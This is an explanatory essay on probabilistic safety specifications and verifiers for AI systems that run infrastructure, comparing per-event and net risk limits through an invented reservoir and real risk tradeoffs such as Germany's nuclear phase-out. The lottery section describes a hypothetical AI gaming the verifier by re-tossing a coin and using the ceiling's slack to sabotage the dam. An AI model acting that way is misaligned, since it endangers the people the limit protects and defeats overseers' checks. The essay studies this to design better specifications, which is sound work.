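# Trading one catastrophe's risk against another's in probabilistic safety specifications

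## What does a safety specification over many simulated futures limit?

A safety specification is a formal statement of which effects of an AI system are acceptable. If the system runs physical equipment or advises the people who do, the specification usually has to be about probabilities, because almost none of the system's actions are certain to be harmless. For example, an engineer might require a controller to keep the yearly chance of a dam failure below some number. To check the requirement, a computer simulates the future many times under the controller's plan and counts the futures in which the dam fails.

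A limit is easy to state for a single harmful event. But most actions affect the risk of several events, and some make one catastrophe more likely and another less likely. The specification then needs a rule for such trades. It can set a separate limit for each event (a per-event bound), so that a fall in one risk cannot offset a rise in another. Or it can allow offsetting by setting one limit on expected harm summed over all the events (a net bound). The same action can satisfy one rule and violate the other, even when everybody accepts the same simulations.

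### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a plan for building AI systems around such a specification. It argues that testing a model before release, including recruiting people to provoke bad behaviour from it, can reveal failures but cannot show that none are left. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. The paper compares this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

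A "guaranteed safe" design surrounds the AI with three components. The world model is a mathematical description that predicts the possible effects of an action and their probabilities. The safety specification defines, in the world model's terms, which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether an action, or a whole policy for choosing actions, meets the specification according to the world model. The AI itself can stay a black box, as long as its proposals pass the check. The paper that proposes this design traces the division of labour to a problem-solving program that Newell and Simon published in 1961.

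In the formal version, the specification is a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the policy passes if it lies in a permissible range. The world model may return a set of probability distributions instead of just one, so it can represent what economists call Knightian uncertainty, to which no one can justifiably assign a probability.

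The verifier's guarantees hold only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for how model error weakens them: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, then a property that holds in the model over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For rare catastrophes, this rule requires a very accurate model. A model that is wrong on one day in a thousand leaves a guarantee of only about 69% over a year of daily steps. To keep the allowance for model error under 1 in 10,000 a year, the daily error would have to stay below roughly 1 in 3.65 million. The rule is pessimistic, since most errors in a model of a river don't lead to deaths. But high average accuracy isn't very reassuring either, because a planner searching for good actions can end up favouring those whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, as Wang, Zhang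 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models*.

One practical way for a verifier to estimate probabilities is to run an ensemble of many simulated futures, with slightly different starting conditions and often different models, and count how often each outcome occurs. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and reserve the term "strong guarantees" for levels 8 and up. Counting outcomes in an ensemble falls roughly in the middle of that scale. As the runs accumulate, an outcome's frequency converges on the model's own probability for it, though any finite number of runs leaves some sampling error.

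### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the idea since 2024. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within an agreed specification. A convincing demonstration was supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

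In version 2.0 of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis (May 2026), Ammann judges a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before and redirects the programme towards making society more resilient. ARIA has moved £18 million, originally meant for fine-tuning AI models, into open-source tools for mathematical modelling and formal proof. It did so because, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), frontier AI was advancing so fast that better tools looked like a more useful investment than specialised AI systems to use them. Cybersecurity comes first among the applications. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

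The plan still includes limits on the probability of physical harm. Ammann's example of a specification is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing, and the list of possible applications includes energy dispatch and water operations. Managing a power grid or a river forces people to trade one catastrophe's risk against another's, which proving that software has no security holes seldom does. The problem of trades is therefore mostly in applications the programme has yet to reach.

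### Why the comparison is between distributions

To tell whether an action raised a risk, one has to compare a world with the action to a world without it. Comparing a single simulated future of each kind doesn't work, because in a chaotic system small differences grow until they alter everything downstream. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives the example of lifting a finger: the disturbance eventually changes the weather, the weather delays a conception by seconds, and a different person is born. Opening a sluice gate likewise changes, given time, which distant storms form and which cars collide. A simulated future with the gate open and one with it shut will each contain disasters that are missing from the other. By this comparison, any action would be to blame for every disaster that occurs only in the future where it was taken.

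*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes a solution that it credits to Armstrong and Levinstein. The solution compares the probability of each outcome given the agent's actions with its probability given the baseline actions, averaging over all outside disturbances in both cases. The result then depends on whether the agent changes how often storms arrive, not on which particular storm arrives.

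Suppose a flood strikes a town in 1 year out of 50, whatever an AI system does, but the AI's action disturbs the atmosphere enough that a year later the weather in a future with the action is practically independent of the weather in a future without it. The chance of a flood only in the future with the action is then 0.02 × 0.98, or 1.96%. If we compared individual futures in pairs, we would blame the AI for a flood in about 1 pair out of 51, and credit it with preventing one just as often. The probability of a flood is 2% in both distributions of futures, so the difference between the distributions is zero.

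Not every specification that mentions probability gets this benefit. The sample specification in Dalrymple's thesis limits the probability that the AI controller harms someone who, with the same unknowns, would have escaped harm had the AI done nothing. This follows philosophers' counterfactual account of harm, which *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) summarises as saying that a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. But the specification compares each simulated future with a run that has the same unknowns and no AI action, so in the flood case it limits the 1.96%, not the zero. A controller that has no effect on how often floods happen would then violate a 1% limit. This problem arises if the simulation computes the weather from physics that the action can disturb, but not if storms are an outside input, identical in both runs.

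The pairing also cannot offset a rise in one event's probability with a fall in another's, because it does not count futures in which the AI saved someone. A difference between two distributions includes both increases and decreases in probability, so it is the natural quantity for discussing trades.

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the broader objection that chaos rules out any adequate world model. They say a model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but not false. They add that an AI that could carry out complicated plans very reliably would itself be evidence that the world is predictable enough to model. This second reply seems less convincing for side effects than for plans. An AI may reliably achieve its goal without anyone, including the AI, knowing how its plan changes the chance of a flood forty miles downstream. Dalrymple was more cautious in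 the thesis for ARIA, seeking early applications that are "not swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions", although the list of candidates included weather and climate prediction.

### The risk vector, and an invented reservoir

In an invented example, a reservoir sits above a valley of 20,000 people, and its hydroelectric station serves a city of 2 million. An AI system proposes keeping the water higher than engineers do now. Higher water stores more energy for heatwaves, when electricity demand peaks, but leaves less room to catch a flood. At the present level, the dam fails in 1 year out of 10,000 and a heatwave blackout hits the city in 1 year out of 100. At the higher level, the dam fails in 2 years out of 10,000 and a blackout hits in 1 year out of 200. A dam failure kills 10,000 people and a blackout kills 300. The two never occur in the same year.

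Dam failure and blackout are harm events, which are defined bad outcomes that either happen or don't in a simulated future. An action's risk vector, p = (p₁, …, pₖ), lists the probabilities of the k harm events. Here k is 2, and with dam failure listed first, the high reservoir has p = (0.0002, 0.005). The baseline is the course of events we compare the action with, and b is its risk vector. The baseline here is the present reservoir level, which has b = (0.0001, 0.01), so the change is p − b = (+0.0001, −0.005).

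| Invented reservoir, yearly figures | Present level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of dam failure (10,000 deaths) | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Probability of heatwave blackout (300 deaths) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| Expected deaths from dam failure | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Expected deaths from blackouts | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Expected deaths in total | 4.0 | 3.5 |

So the expected number of deaths falls by half a person a year while the chance of a dam failure doubles. The bottom three rows use information from outside the risk vector, because the vector doesn't include how bad each event is. It also leaves out who suffers and how often disasters coincide. Under the condition that the two events never happen in the same year, the death toll in any year can only be zero, 300 or 10,000.

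All these probabilities are assumed to be exact. If the world model returned a set of distributions instead, each entry of the vector would be a range, and a cautious verifier would have to check the limit against every distribution in the set.

### What counts as an increase

Whether the dam's 0.0001 counts as an increase in risk depends on the baseline, and several baselines are defensible. Naiff and Goel discuss the usual candidates. Comparing against the state of the world when the AI starts up works badly, because it gives the AI an incentive to reverse whatever other people change. Inaction is the more natural baseline, and both ARIA theses use it in their examples. But "the AI does nothing" can mean that nobody ever switched the AI on, or that the AI is in charge and idle. If a self-driving car is about to enter a curve, an idle controller means a crash, so nearly any manoeuvre would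 look safe by comparison.

At the invented reservoir, these two readings of inaction give opposite results for the same dam, water level and simulations. If nobody had switched the AI on, the engineers would have kept the water at its present level. Compared with that practice, the high level doubles the risk of dam failure. If the AI is in charge and never touches the gates, the water rises until a wet year sends it over the top of the dam. Suppose an unattended dam fails in 5 years out of 10,000, another invented number. Compared with that, the high level, at 2 in 10,000, cuts the risk of dam failure by more than half.

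Present practice is the better baseline for equipment that people already run, but it changes over time, so a rule against increasing risk protects whatever arrangement is currently in force. Once the high water level has been routine for ten years, it is the present practice. Lowering the water would then count as an increase in blackout risk, from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100, and the rule would forbid it.

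Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm that uses neither inaction nor habit as its baseline. An event can cause harm only if the outcome falls below a "default utility", the level of welfare that is normal in the context. The definition takes that level as given, so somebody still has to decide what is normal. A ceiling on the probability itself, such as one dam failure in 5,000 years, needs no baseline, but somebody has to choose the ceiling. The reservoir example uses present practice, the lower water level, as its baseline.

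### One language for both rules

Dalrymple and colleagues mention two formal languages in which one might write a probabilistic specification. One is probabilistic computation tree logic, which in its standard form puts a bound on one probability at a time. The other is a "conjunction of linear inequalities of reachability probabilities". A reachability probability is the chance that the simulated world ever enters a given set of states within the period in question, for example the states in which the dam has burst. The entries of a risk vector are exactly this kind of quantity. A linear inequality multiplies each entry by a fixed number, adds up the results and requires the sum to stay at or below a limit:

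a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₖpₖ ≤ c

A conjunction is a list of such inequalities, all of which must hold.

Separate limits fit this form, with one inequality for each event and every other coefficient at zero. For the reservoir, with both limits at the present level of risk, the list is

p₁ ≤ 0.0001 and p₂ ≤ 0.01

The high reservoir fails it, because its p₁ is 0.0002. A net bound fits the form equally well and takes a single line. Its coefficients are severity weights, the numbers that say how much one occurrence of each event counts. With deaths as the weights and the limit again at the present level, the specification is

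10,000p₁ + 300p₂ ≤ 4.0

The high reservoir passes with a value of 3.5. Limits on the change from the baseline are also linear, because b₁ and b₂ are fixed once the modeller has run the baseline.

A net bound still only limits expected deaths; it does not require the AI to minimise them. Dalrymple and colleagues insist on this distinction, saying that an AI should be able to satisfy a specification completely and gain nothing by pushing further. An AI under the net bound therefore has no reason to reduce expected deaths from 3.5 to 3.4. But it may let them rise to 4.0, including by increasing the risk to the valley.

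So the formal language does not favour either rule, and the paper does not choose one. Some of its informal examples read like separate conditions. For instance, a climate-managing AI is to stabilise the climate without compromising the health of the ecosystem, and the wording does not suggest that a large enough gain in climate stability could make up for harm to the ecosystem. But these examples are sketches of a few lines each, too brief to be read as a considered position. The paper says that society should ideally settle the criteria themselves by collective deliberation. Ammann still lists as an open problem how the people affected by a specification should come to a legitimate decision about acceptable risks and trade-offs.

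Over 10,000 years at the hypothetical reservoir, the high water level would lead to an average of 50 fewer blackouts, one more dam failure, and 5,000 fewer deaths overall. Should the verifier pass the high water level?

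## How often does reducing one risk increase another?

The reservoir is invented, but regulators have dealt with similar real trade-offs for decades. Graham and Wiener (1995) argue in *Risk vs. Risk* that a policy against one risk can introduce others, which may cancel part of its benefit. The target risk is the one a measure is meant to reduce, and a countervailing risk is one the measure increases. The AI system at the reservoir proposes keeping the water high to prevent blackouts, so blackouts are the target risk and dam failure is the countervailing risk. If the water were already high and engineers proposed lowering it to protect the valley, the labels would swap, though the probabilities at each water level would be the same.

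In a later article, Wiener compared the risks that regulation creates to iatrogenic illnesses, which are caused by medical treatment. He argued that regulators should manage these risks.

### Four kinds of tradeoff, and a way out

Graham and Wiener sort tradeoffs by whether the risk that increases involves the same kind of harm as the risk being reduced, and whether it falls on the same people.

| | Same people | Different people |
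|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | Risk offset: travellers avoid plane crashes and die in car crashes | Risk transfer: a levee keeps a flood out of one town and sends it to the next |
| Different kind of harm | Risk substitution: a drug prevents a patient's heart attack but causes internal bleeding | Risk transformation: a nuclear plant closes, and people near a coal plant breathe dirtier air |

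Two of these terms also have broader meanings. In a net bound, an "offset" is any fall in one event's probability that counts against a rise in another's, whoever benefits. People also often use "risk transfer" for any change that lowers some people's risk and raises other people's, even if the harms differ.

The hypothetical reservoir is a risk transformation because both the harm and the people harmed differ. A dam failure drowns people in the valley, and a blackout exposes people in the city to heat. An analyst who described both harms simply as death would call it a risk transfer. A death counts the same under all four kinds of tradeoff if the net bound weights severity by deaths.

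Some options avoid the trade by lowering the target risk and the countervailing risk together. Graham and Wiener call these options "risk-superior." A spillway is the channel that lets floodwater past a dam. Suppose engineers at the invented reservoir could build a larger one that would cut the chance of dam failure by three quarters at either water level. With the new spillway and high water, the dam would fail in 1 year out of 20,000 and a blackout would hit in 1 year out of 200. Both risks would be half of today's, and expected deaths would fall from 4.0 to 2.0 a year. The combination would meet separate limits on each risk as well as a net limit.

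The spillway costs money, and it doesn't permanently remove the trade-off. Once it is built, the engineers could also keep the water low, which would reduce the chance of dam failure to 1 in 40,000 per year. Keeping the water high would double that chance.

### Coal power after Germany's nuclear phase-out

The most thoroughly measured case is Germany's nuclear phase-out. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government took eight of the country's seventeen reactors offline almost at once to reduce the risk of a nuclear accident, and two more closed by the end of 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what replaced the lost electricity and how many people the replacement killed.

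The three economists used machine learning to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. A simple comparison of the years before and after 2011 would have included the effects of falling coal prices, the closure of old plants and the growth of wind and solar power. The economists trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on about 4.5 million hourly records of German power plants and cross-border connections from 2015 to 2017. The inputs included electricity demand, weather, fuel costs and the features of each plant. They then used the model to predict every plant's output from 2010 to 2017, both with the actual reactor closures and with the reactors still running at 80% of capacity on average, which would have left less demand for other plants to meet.

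In the scenario with the phase-out, nuclear plants produced 53.2 terawatt-hours less a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 of these, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3. The economists multiplied each plant's extra output by its reported emission rates, then converted the pollution into deaths using published estimates of the health damage from large European coal plants. They estimated more than 1,100 additional deaths a year.

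The method does not provide standard errors for this number. On data held back from training, the model explained 61% of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93% of the variation in their annual output, so it predicts yearly totals much better than single hours. Jarvis and colleagues also estimated the health damage with a second method, using readings from pollution monitors near the plants. This put the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion a year, compared with $8.7 billion from the first method. At the $7.9 million they assign to a life, $4.3 billion corresponds to about 540 deaths. The second method covers fewer pollutants and only people living within 20 km of a plant, which probably explains part of the gap. Germany might also have built less wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors. Assuming that it would have reduces the estimated pollution damage by about an eighth.

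The estimate of the total cost also fell in revision. The working paper put it at about $12 billion a year, including climate damage and more expensive electricity. The version Jarvis and colleagues published in 2022 gives €3 to €8 billion, and *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) says this version uses data up to 2019. At the other extreme, *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the campaign group WePlanet, claims 24,000 premature deaths in total. If that covers the fifteen years since 2011, it comes to 1,600 a year, although that period also includes the closure of Germany's last reactors.

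Earlier studies put the cost of nuclear accidents and waste at a few dollars per megawatt-hour, which makes the benefit of the phase-out about $0.2 billion a year. If that cost were ten times higher, the benefit would still be only $2 billion a year. Jarvis and colleagues also calculated how likely an accident on the scale of Fukushima would have to be for the phase-out to break even. If the phase-out costs $12 billion a year, as they estimate, and an accident would cost $750 billion, the chance of an accident over 21 years would have to be 33%.

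For comparison, they cite an estimate that the world's reactors have a 50% chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of those reactors, so if they were as dangerous as the average, its chance of an accident over 21 years was at most 1%. Even at the lowest published cost of the phase-out, €3 billion a year, that chance would have to be a little under 10% for the phase-out to break even. The phase-out would therefore still have a net expected cost even if the estimated death toll were far off. A sufficiently risk-averse government could still prefer it, as the working paper acknowledges, but would have to be extremely risk-averse.

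Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), cited by Jarvis and colleagues, found that after Japan shut down its nuclear reactors, electricity prices rose, people used less electricity as a result, and more of them died in very cold weather.

### Road deaths after September 2001

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US government grounded commercial flights for only a few days, but many Americans avoided flying for months. Air passenger miles were 20% lower that October than a year earlier, and still 12% lower in December. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, tested whether some of these people drove instead and died on the road. Traffic on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance driving, had been growing by 1% a year. In the last three months of 2001, it was 5.2% higher than a year earlier.

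As his counterfactual, Gigerenzer used the average number of fatal crashes in each calendar month from 1996 to 2000, plus nine a month because the first eight months of 2001 had run slightly above that average. From October 2001 to September 2002 there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline predicted, which he converted to 1,595 deaths, six times the number of passengers who died on the four planes. The excess disappeared after a year, when traffic returned to normal. He warns that a study of this kind cannot rule out every other explanation.

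The estimated effect depends heavily on the baseline. For the last three months of 2001, Gigerenzer's method gives about 340 extra deaths. Projecting the trend from January to August 2001 instead gives 1,018 for the same three months. An analysis that controlled for weather and road conditions as well as time trends found 327 a month, and possibly 2,300 over the whole period. All three estimates show an increase, but they differ by a factor of three for the same quarter, even in a country that records nearly every fatal crash.

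The increase in road deaths is better established than its cause. Deaths rose by more than the extra miles driven would explain, and some researchers think stress made people drive worse. If so, some of the victims would have died even if nobody had given up flying. New airport security may also have discouraged people from flying, so fear may not have been the only reason they drove.

Evidence from Europe suggests that whether avoiding one risk increases another depends on what people do instead. After the 2004 bombings of commuter trains in Madrid, Spaniards took fewer trains, but Gigerenzer reports that road traffic and fatal road accidents both fell. After the 2005 London bombings, Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, found fewer journeys on the Underground and more cycling. Over six months there were 214 additional cyclist casualties, a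 rise of 15.4%, but no detectable increase in car accidents. The London figure includes injuries, so it isn't comparable with the American death toll.

### Child seats on aircraft

In the third case the tradeoff is a prediction, and it has helped keep the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from requiring safety seats for infants on planes. The FAA agrees that an infant is safer in a properly secured safety seat than on a parent's lap. But a requirement would make many families buy an extra ticket, and some would drive instead, which is more dangerous. According to the FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011), requiring the seats for children under two would add 72 transport deaths over 10 years and 115 over 15 years.

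Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003) had already examined the same question in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children Traveling on Commercial Airplanes*. They had no existing rule to observe, so they modelled both sides of the trade-off. They estimated that child seats would prevent about 0.4 deaths of young children a year. *Infants in Airplanes* (2003), a commentary for clinicians, gives the range as 0.05 to 1.6, depending on the assumptions.

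They calculated that 5 to 10% of families would have to switch to driving before the rule did more harm than good, but did not settle on one figure for the road deaths. According to the University of Washington's announcement of the study (2003), at $200 per round trip, the rule would cost $1.28 billion for each life saved, which implies one life saved for every 6.4 million round trips.

The FAA's total comes to 7 or 8 additional deaths a year. Because the rule would save only 0.4 lives, that total is almost entirely an estimate of road deaths, which depends on how families would respond to the price of a seat. Newman and his colleagues expected only a small net increase in deaths and injuries, and none if seats were cheap enough. If airlines charged almost nothing for infants' seats, the rule might come close to a risk-superior move, though somebody other than the parents would pay for it.

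The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, has examined this argument about diversion to the roads. It traces the argument to a 1995 FAA report, which assumed, among other things, that the seats would displace other passengers and that families would pay higher charges. The NTSB also expected a restraint requirement to have effects in general aviation, which covers private and other non-airline flying and in which 622 people died in 2003. A calculation that considers only airline deaths and the ways the rule might backfire would leave out this side benefit.

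### Is tradeoff analysis biased against acting?

Rascoff and Revesz (2002) argue in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* that regulators, courts and scholars look for countervailing harms more readily than for side benefits, although there is no reason in principle to count one and not the other. An analysis that includes only the harmful side effects makes measures look worse than they are, and so favours the status quo.

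The German figures illustrate how much such an analysis could miss. In the working paper's estimate, the phase-out added 36.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and the 1,100 deaths each year, or about one death per 33,000 tonnes. A climate policy that cut output at the same plants would prevent deaths at roughly the same rate. An analysis that includes the deaths from closing reactors should therefore also include the deaths that closing coal plants would prevent.

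Suspicion of this kind of analysis was already strong when Graham and Wiener's book appeared. In *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of the book, Esty recounts that Carol Browner, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, had deleted risk from the agency's list of guiding principles, reportedly at the urging of environmental leaders. Many environmentalists thought that putting risk analysis at the centre of the agency's work held regulation back.

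The natural reply is that analysts should count both ancillary benefits and countervailing risks, and that a habit of counting only one doesn't discredit the method. In 2003, when Graham ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, the office told agencies in Circular A-4 to consider both and hold them to the same standard of evidence.

Regulators sometimes do count side benefits. When the Environmental Protection Agency limited mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants in 2012, it valued the measurable benefits of reducing those pollutants at $4 to $6 million a year. Side benefits, mostly from less soot, brought the total to between $37 billion and $90 billion. An agency that wants to regulate has good reason to look for side benefits, while an industry that opposes the regulation has good reason to look for countervailing risks. So the bias seems to depend more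 on who does the analysis than on the method. Requiring an analysis to count both helps only if somebody looks equally hard for both. *Putting risk-risk tradeoffs in perspective* (Hansen and Tickner, 2008) responds to Graham and Wiener in an exchange over the precautionary principle.

Researchers chose most of these cases because they suspected that reducing one risk had increased another, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. They do show that the second risk can be larger than the first. A specification that limited only nuclear accidents would have allowed the German phase-out, which may have caused hundreds of deaths a year. But a specification that adds up all expected deaths depends on estimates like the FAA's, and would have rejected a child-seat requirement based on a guess about how many families would drive instead of fly.

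## What follows if every harmful event has its own limit?

High water at the invented reservoir halves the risk of a blackout, so it meets any blackout limit that the present level meets. If each event has its own limit, whether the specification allows high water therefore depends only on what kind of limit it sets on dam failure and how tight that limit is.

### Ceilings and increase limits

A ceiling limits the probability of each event i, so that pᵢ ≤ cᵢ. An increase limit restricts how much an action may raise each event's probability above the baseline, so that pᵢ − bᵢ ≤ dᵢ. If every dᵢ is zero, the specification is a no-increase rule.

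| Invented reservoir: limit on dam failure | Present level (1 in 10,000) | High level (2 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 1.5 in 10,000 | Passes | Fails |
| Ceiling of 3 in 10,000 | Passes | Passes |
| No increase over the present level | Passes | Fails |

As long as the baseline stays fixed, an increase limit is a ceiling at bᵢ + dᵢ. The two differ when the baseline changes or is already dangerous. Suppose the dam were older and had a 5 in 10,000 chance of failing each year at the present water level. A ceiling of 1.5 in 10,000 would rule out both leaving the dam alone and making a repair that cut the risk to 3 in 10,000, while a no-increase rule would allow both.

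Loose ceilings, by contrast, can allow needless risk. With ceilings of 3 in 10,000 for dam failure and 2 in 100 for blackouts, a plan that doubled both of today's risks and gained nothing would still be acceptable.

### Checking several limits at once

To check one fixed plan, the verifier estimates the probability of each harmful event under that plan and compares it with the event's limit. It is harder to find out whether any plan meets all the limits at once, because a plan can involve thousands of decisions. Low water meets only the limit for dam failure, 1 in 10,000, and high water meets only the limit for blackouts, 1 in 200.

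*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) shows how to solve this problem for Markov decision processes, a common type of world model. Each state in such a process has a choice of actions, and the chosen action determines the probabilities of the possible next states. A strategy specifies which action to take, possibly at random, given everything that has happened so far.

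Their introductory example has one decision, three actions and two good outcomes. The first action achieves outcome A with probability 0.6 and never achieves outcome B. The second achieves B with probability 0.8 and never achieves A. The third achieves each with probability 0.5. Suppose a specification requires a probability of at least 0.55 for A and at least 0.2 for B. None of the three actions meets both requirements, but tossing a fair coin to choose between the first and the third does, with probabilities of 0.55 for A and 0.25 for B.

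The achievable set contains every pair of probabilities that some strategy can match or exceed. On a graph, the three actions are the points (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5), and randomising between actions fills in the straight lines that join them. The outer edge, which runs from the first action through the third to the second, is the Pareto curve. From any point on this curve, no strategy can raise the chance of one outcome without lowering the chance of the other.

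For longer sequences of decisions, Etessami and his co-authors turn the problem into a linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities that standard algorithms can either solve or prove unsolvable. The unknowns are the expected number of times the strategy takes each action in each state. For every state, expected departures minus expected arrivals must equal the probability of starting there. The probability of a final outcome is the total expected arrivals into the states where it holds, and each limit is one more linear inequality. If the program has a solution, the strategy chooses each action in a state in proportion to the expected number of times it is taken there.

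This method requires good outcomes to be likely enough, so a limit on harm has to be turned round. Instead of requiring dam failure to have a probability of at most 1.5 in 10,000, the verifier requires the dam to survive the year with a probability of at least 0.99985. The invented reservoir has one decision, so the program is tiny. If h is the probability of choosing high water, the two limits are

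0.0001(1 − h) + 0.0002h ≤ 0.00015 and 0.01(1 − h) + 0.005h ≤ 0.01

The second holds for any h, and the first holds as long as h is at most one half.

The time needed to test a set of limits grows only polynomially with the size of the model, but a river model can be very large because the number of states multiplies with every quantity it tracks. Ten quantities with 100 possible values each make 10²⁰ states. Computing the whole Pareto curve exactly can take more than polynomial time, because the number of its corners can grow faster than any polynomial even with two outcomes.

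Etessami and colleagues therefore approximate the curve to within a chosen percentage. For catastrophes, this percentage has to be tiny. A 1% error could replace a strategy that gives the dam a 0.9999 probability of surviving the year with one that gives it a 0.99 probability, making failure a hundred times as likely. Testing one given set of limits doesn't require the approximation.

*Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) reports that linear programming also copes badly with large models and with deadlines such as "within a year". The paper's method optimises a weighted sum of the objectives, adjusts the weights and repeats, and it ran up to 150 times faster on the test problems. The weights guide the search and don't measure how bad each event is. They can also prove that no strategy meets every limit. Suppose the reservoir had to keep the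 probability of dam failure, p₁, to 1 in 10,000 and the probability of a blackout, p₂, to 1 in 200. The sum 50p₁ + p₂ is 0.015 at both water levels, and therefore for every mixture of them. Meeting both limits would require a sum of 0.01 or less, so no strategy can do it.

A controller's designer wants to know whether at least one strategy meets all the limits. If nobody knows how an AI will use its freedom, the verifier has to check whether every strategy meets them. This check is simpler in one way, because the verifier can take each limit separately and look for the strategy that does worst on it.

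Current work on safe reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error under safety limits, uses the same form of specification. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) look for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping each of several expected costs below its own limit. If a cost is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, and later costs count as much as earlier ones, the expected cost is the event's probability. A policy in this field is a set of probabilities for choosing each action, so a system trained this way may well randomise.

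### Should a lottery pass?

At the hypothetical reservoir, an AI that isn't allowed to keep the water high every year can toss a fair coin each year to choose between the high level and the present one. The chance of dam failure is then exactly 1.5 in 10,000, and the chance of a blackout is 0.75 in 100. The coin toss meets the tighter limit on dam failure, which keeping the water high every year would exceed.

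One can reasonably argue for accepting the coin toss. The specification limits a probability, and before the toss that probability is 1.5 in 10,000. If engineers could get the same figure by holding the water at an intermediate level, the people in the valley would be equally likely to drown under either plan. Anyone who accepts the intermediate level but rejects the coin toss therefore needs a reason for treating them differently.

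One reason is that the verdict depends on when the verifier checks the plan. Once the coin has come up heads, the plan is to keep the water high, with a 2 in 10,000 chance of dam failure, and the verifier would reject that plan if the AI submitted it after the toss. An AI could also exploit the timing by asking for a second toss whenever the first comes up tails. With two tosses, the chance of high water is three quarters and the chance of dam failure is 1.75 in 10,000, which is over the ceiling, but both tosses pass if the verifier checks each as a new plan.

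In a more extreme lottery, the AI keeps the present water level but deliberately destroys the dam with a probability of 1 in 20,000 a year. The total chance of dam failure stays just under 1.5 in 10,000, so this plan also passes. The ceiling was presumably set above today's risk to leave room for ordinary operation, but it doesn't prevent the AI from using that room for sabotage.

The specification could require every action in a lottery to pass on its own. This would reject both the coin toss and the sabotage. It would also make some specifications impossible to meet, including the one in the three-action example, and the linear program would no longer be enough to tell whether a specification can be met, because its solution may be a mixture. The verifier could also repeat the check at every decision, using the latest information. But a fixed ceiling doesn't work well in the middle of a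 disaster. If a record flood is already on its way, every possible action might leave the dam with a 10% chance of failing, and the verifier would reject them all. An increase limit still works in that case if the verifier recalculates the baseline from the current state.

Requiring every action to pass seems the better choice for an AI that controls its own random numbers. At the reservoir, this would result in one more blackout every 400 years than the coin toss would, and an intermediate water level might prevent that extra blackout.

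### What separate limits are good for

Separate limits need no severity weights, so nobody has to say how many blackouts are as bad as one dam failure, which people in the valley and the city might never agree on. But whoever chooses the limits still makes that judgement implicitly. For example, lowering the dam limit from 3 to 1.5 in 10,000 rules out the high water level, which means accepting 50 more blackouts over 10,000 years to avoid one dam failure.

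Separate limits are also easier to audit. A dam engineer can check the limit on dam failure without knowing anything about the city's electricity demand, and an overoptimistic forecast of blackouts can't change the result. If a limit is breached, the engineer can tell which one and by how much.

The main advantage is that reducing one risk can't justify exceeding the limit on another. If the AI found a way to end blackouts completely, a limit of 4.0 total expected deaths a year would let the chance of dam failure rise to 4 in 10,000. A separate limit on dam failure would not change.

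Deontologists think about morality in a similar way. They hold that there are things we must not do to people even for good ends. Some regard these constraints as absolute, while others allow exceptions, especially to avoid a catastrophe (*Deontological ethics*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011). A per-event bound as defined here is absolute. If a blackout killed 300,000 people instead of 300, a dam ceiling of 1.5 in 10,000 would still rule out the high water level. That is hard to defend. *Chaos and Constraints* (Nye, 2014) gives an extreme example of why many people prefer constraints with exceptions. It seems permissible to kill one person painlessly if this saves everyone else in the world from an agonising death.

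### The paralysis objection

A strict no-increase rule would forbid nearly every action. Suppose the AI proposes sending an engineer to inspect the dam. The inspection would make dam failure less likely, but the drive there would slightly increase the probability of a fatal road accident.

A longer list of harm events makes the rule harder to satisfy. If an action were equally likely to raise or lower the probability of each of 20 events, independently of the others, it would have about a 1 in 1 million chance of raising none. In a finite ensemble, sampling error can also make a probability seem to rise when the action has no effect, so only the baseline is certain to satisfy the rule.

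Philosophers have discussed a similar problem for ordinary morality. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue that common moral constraints on doing harm would require people to do as little as possible. They consider this absurd, and so a reason to doubt the constraints. They reach the same conclusion in the abstract of the later journal version.

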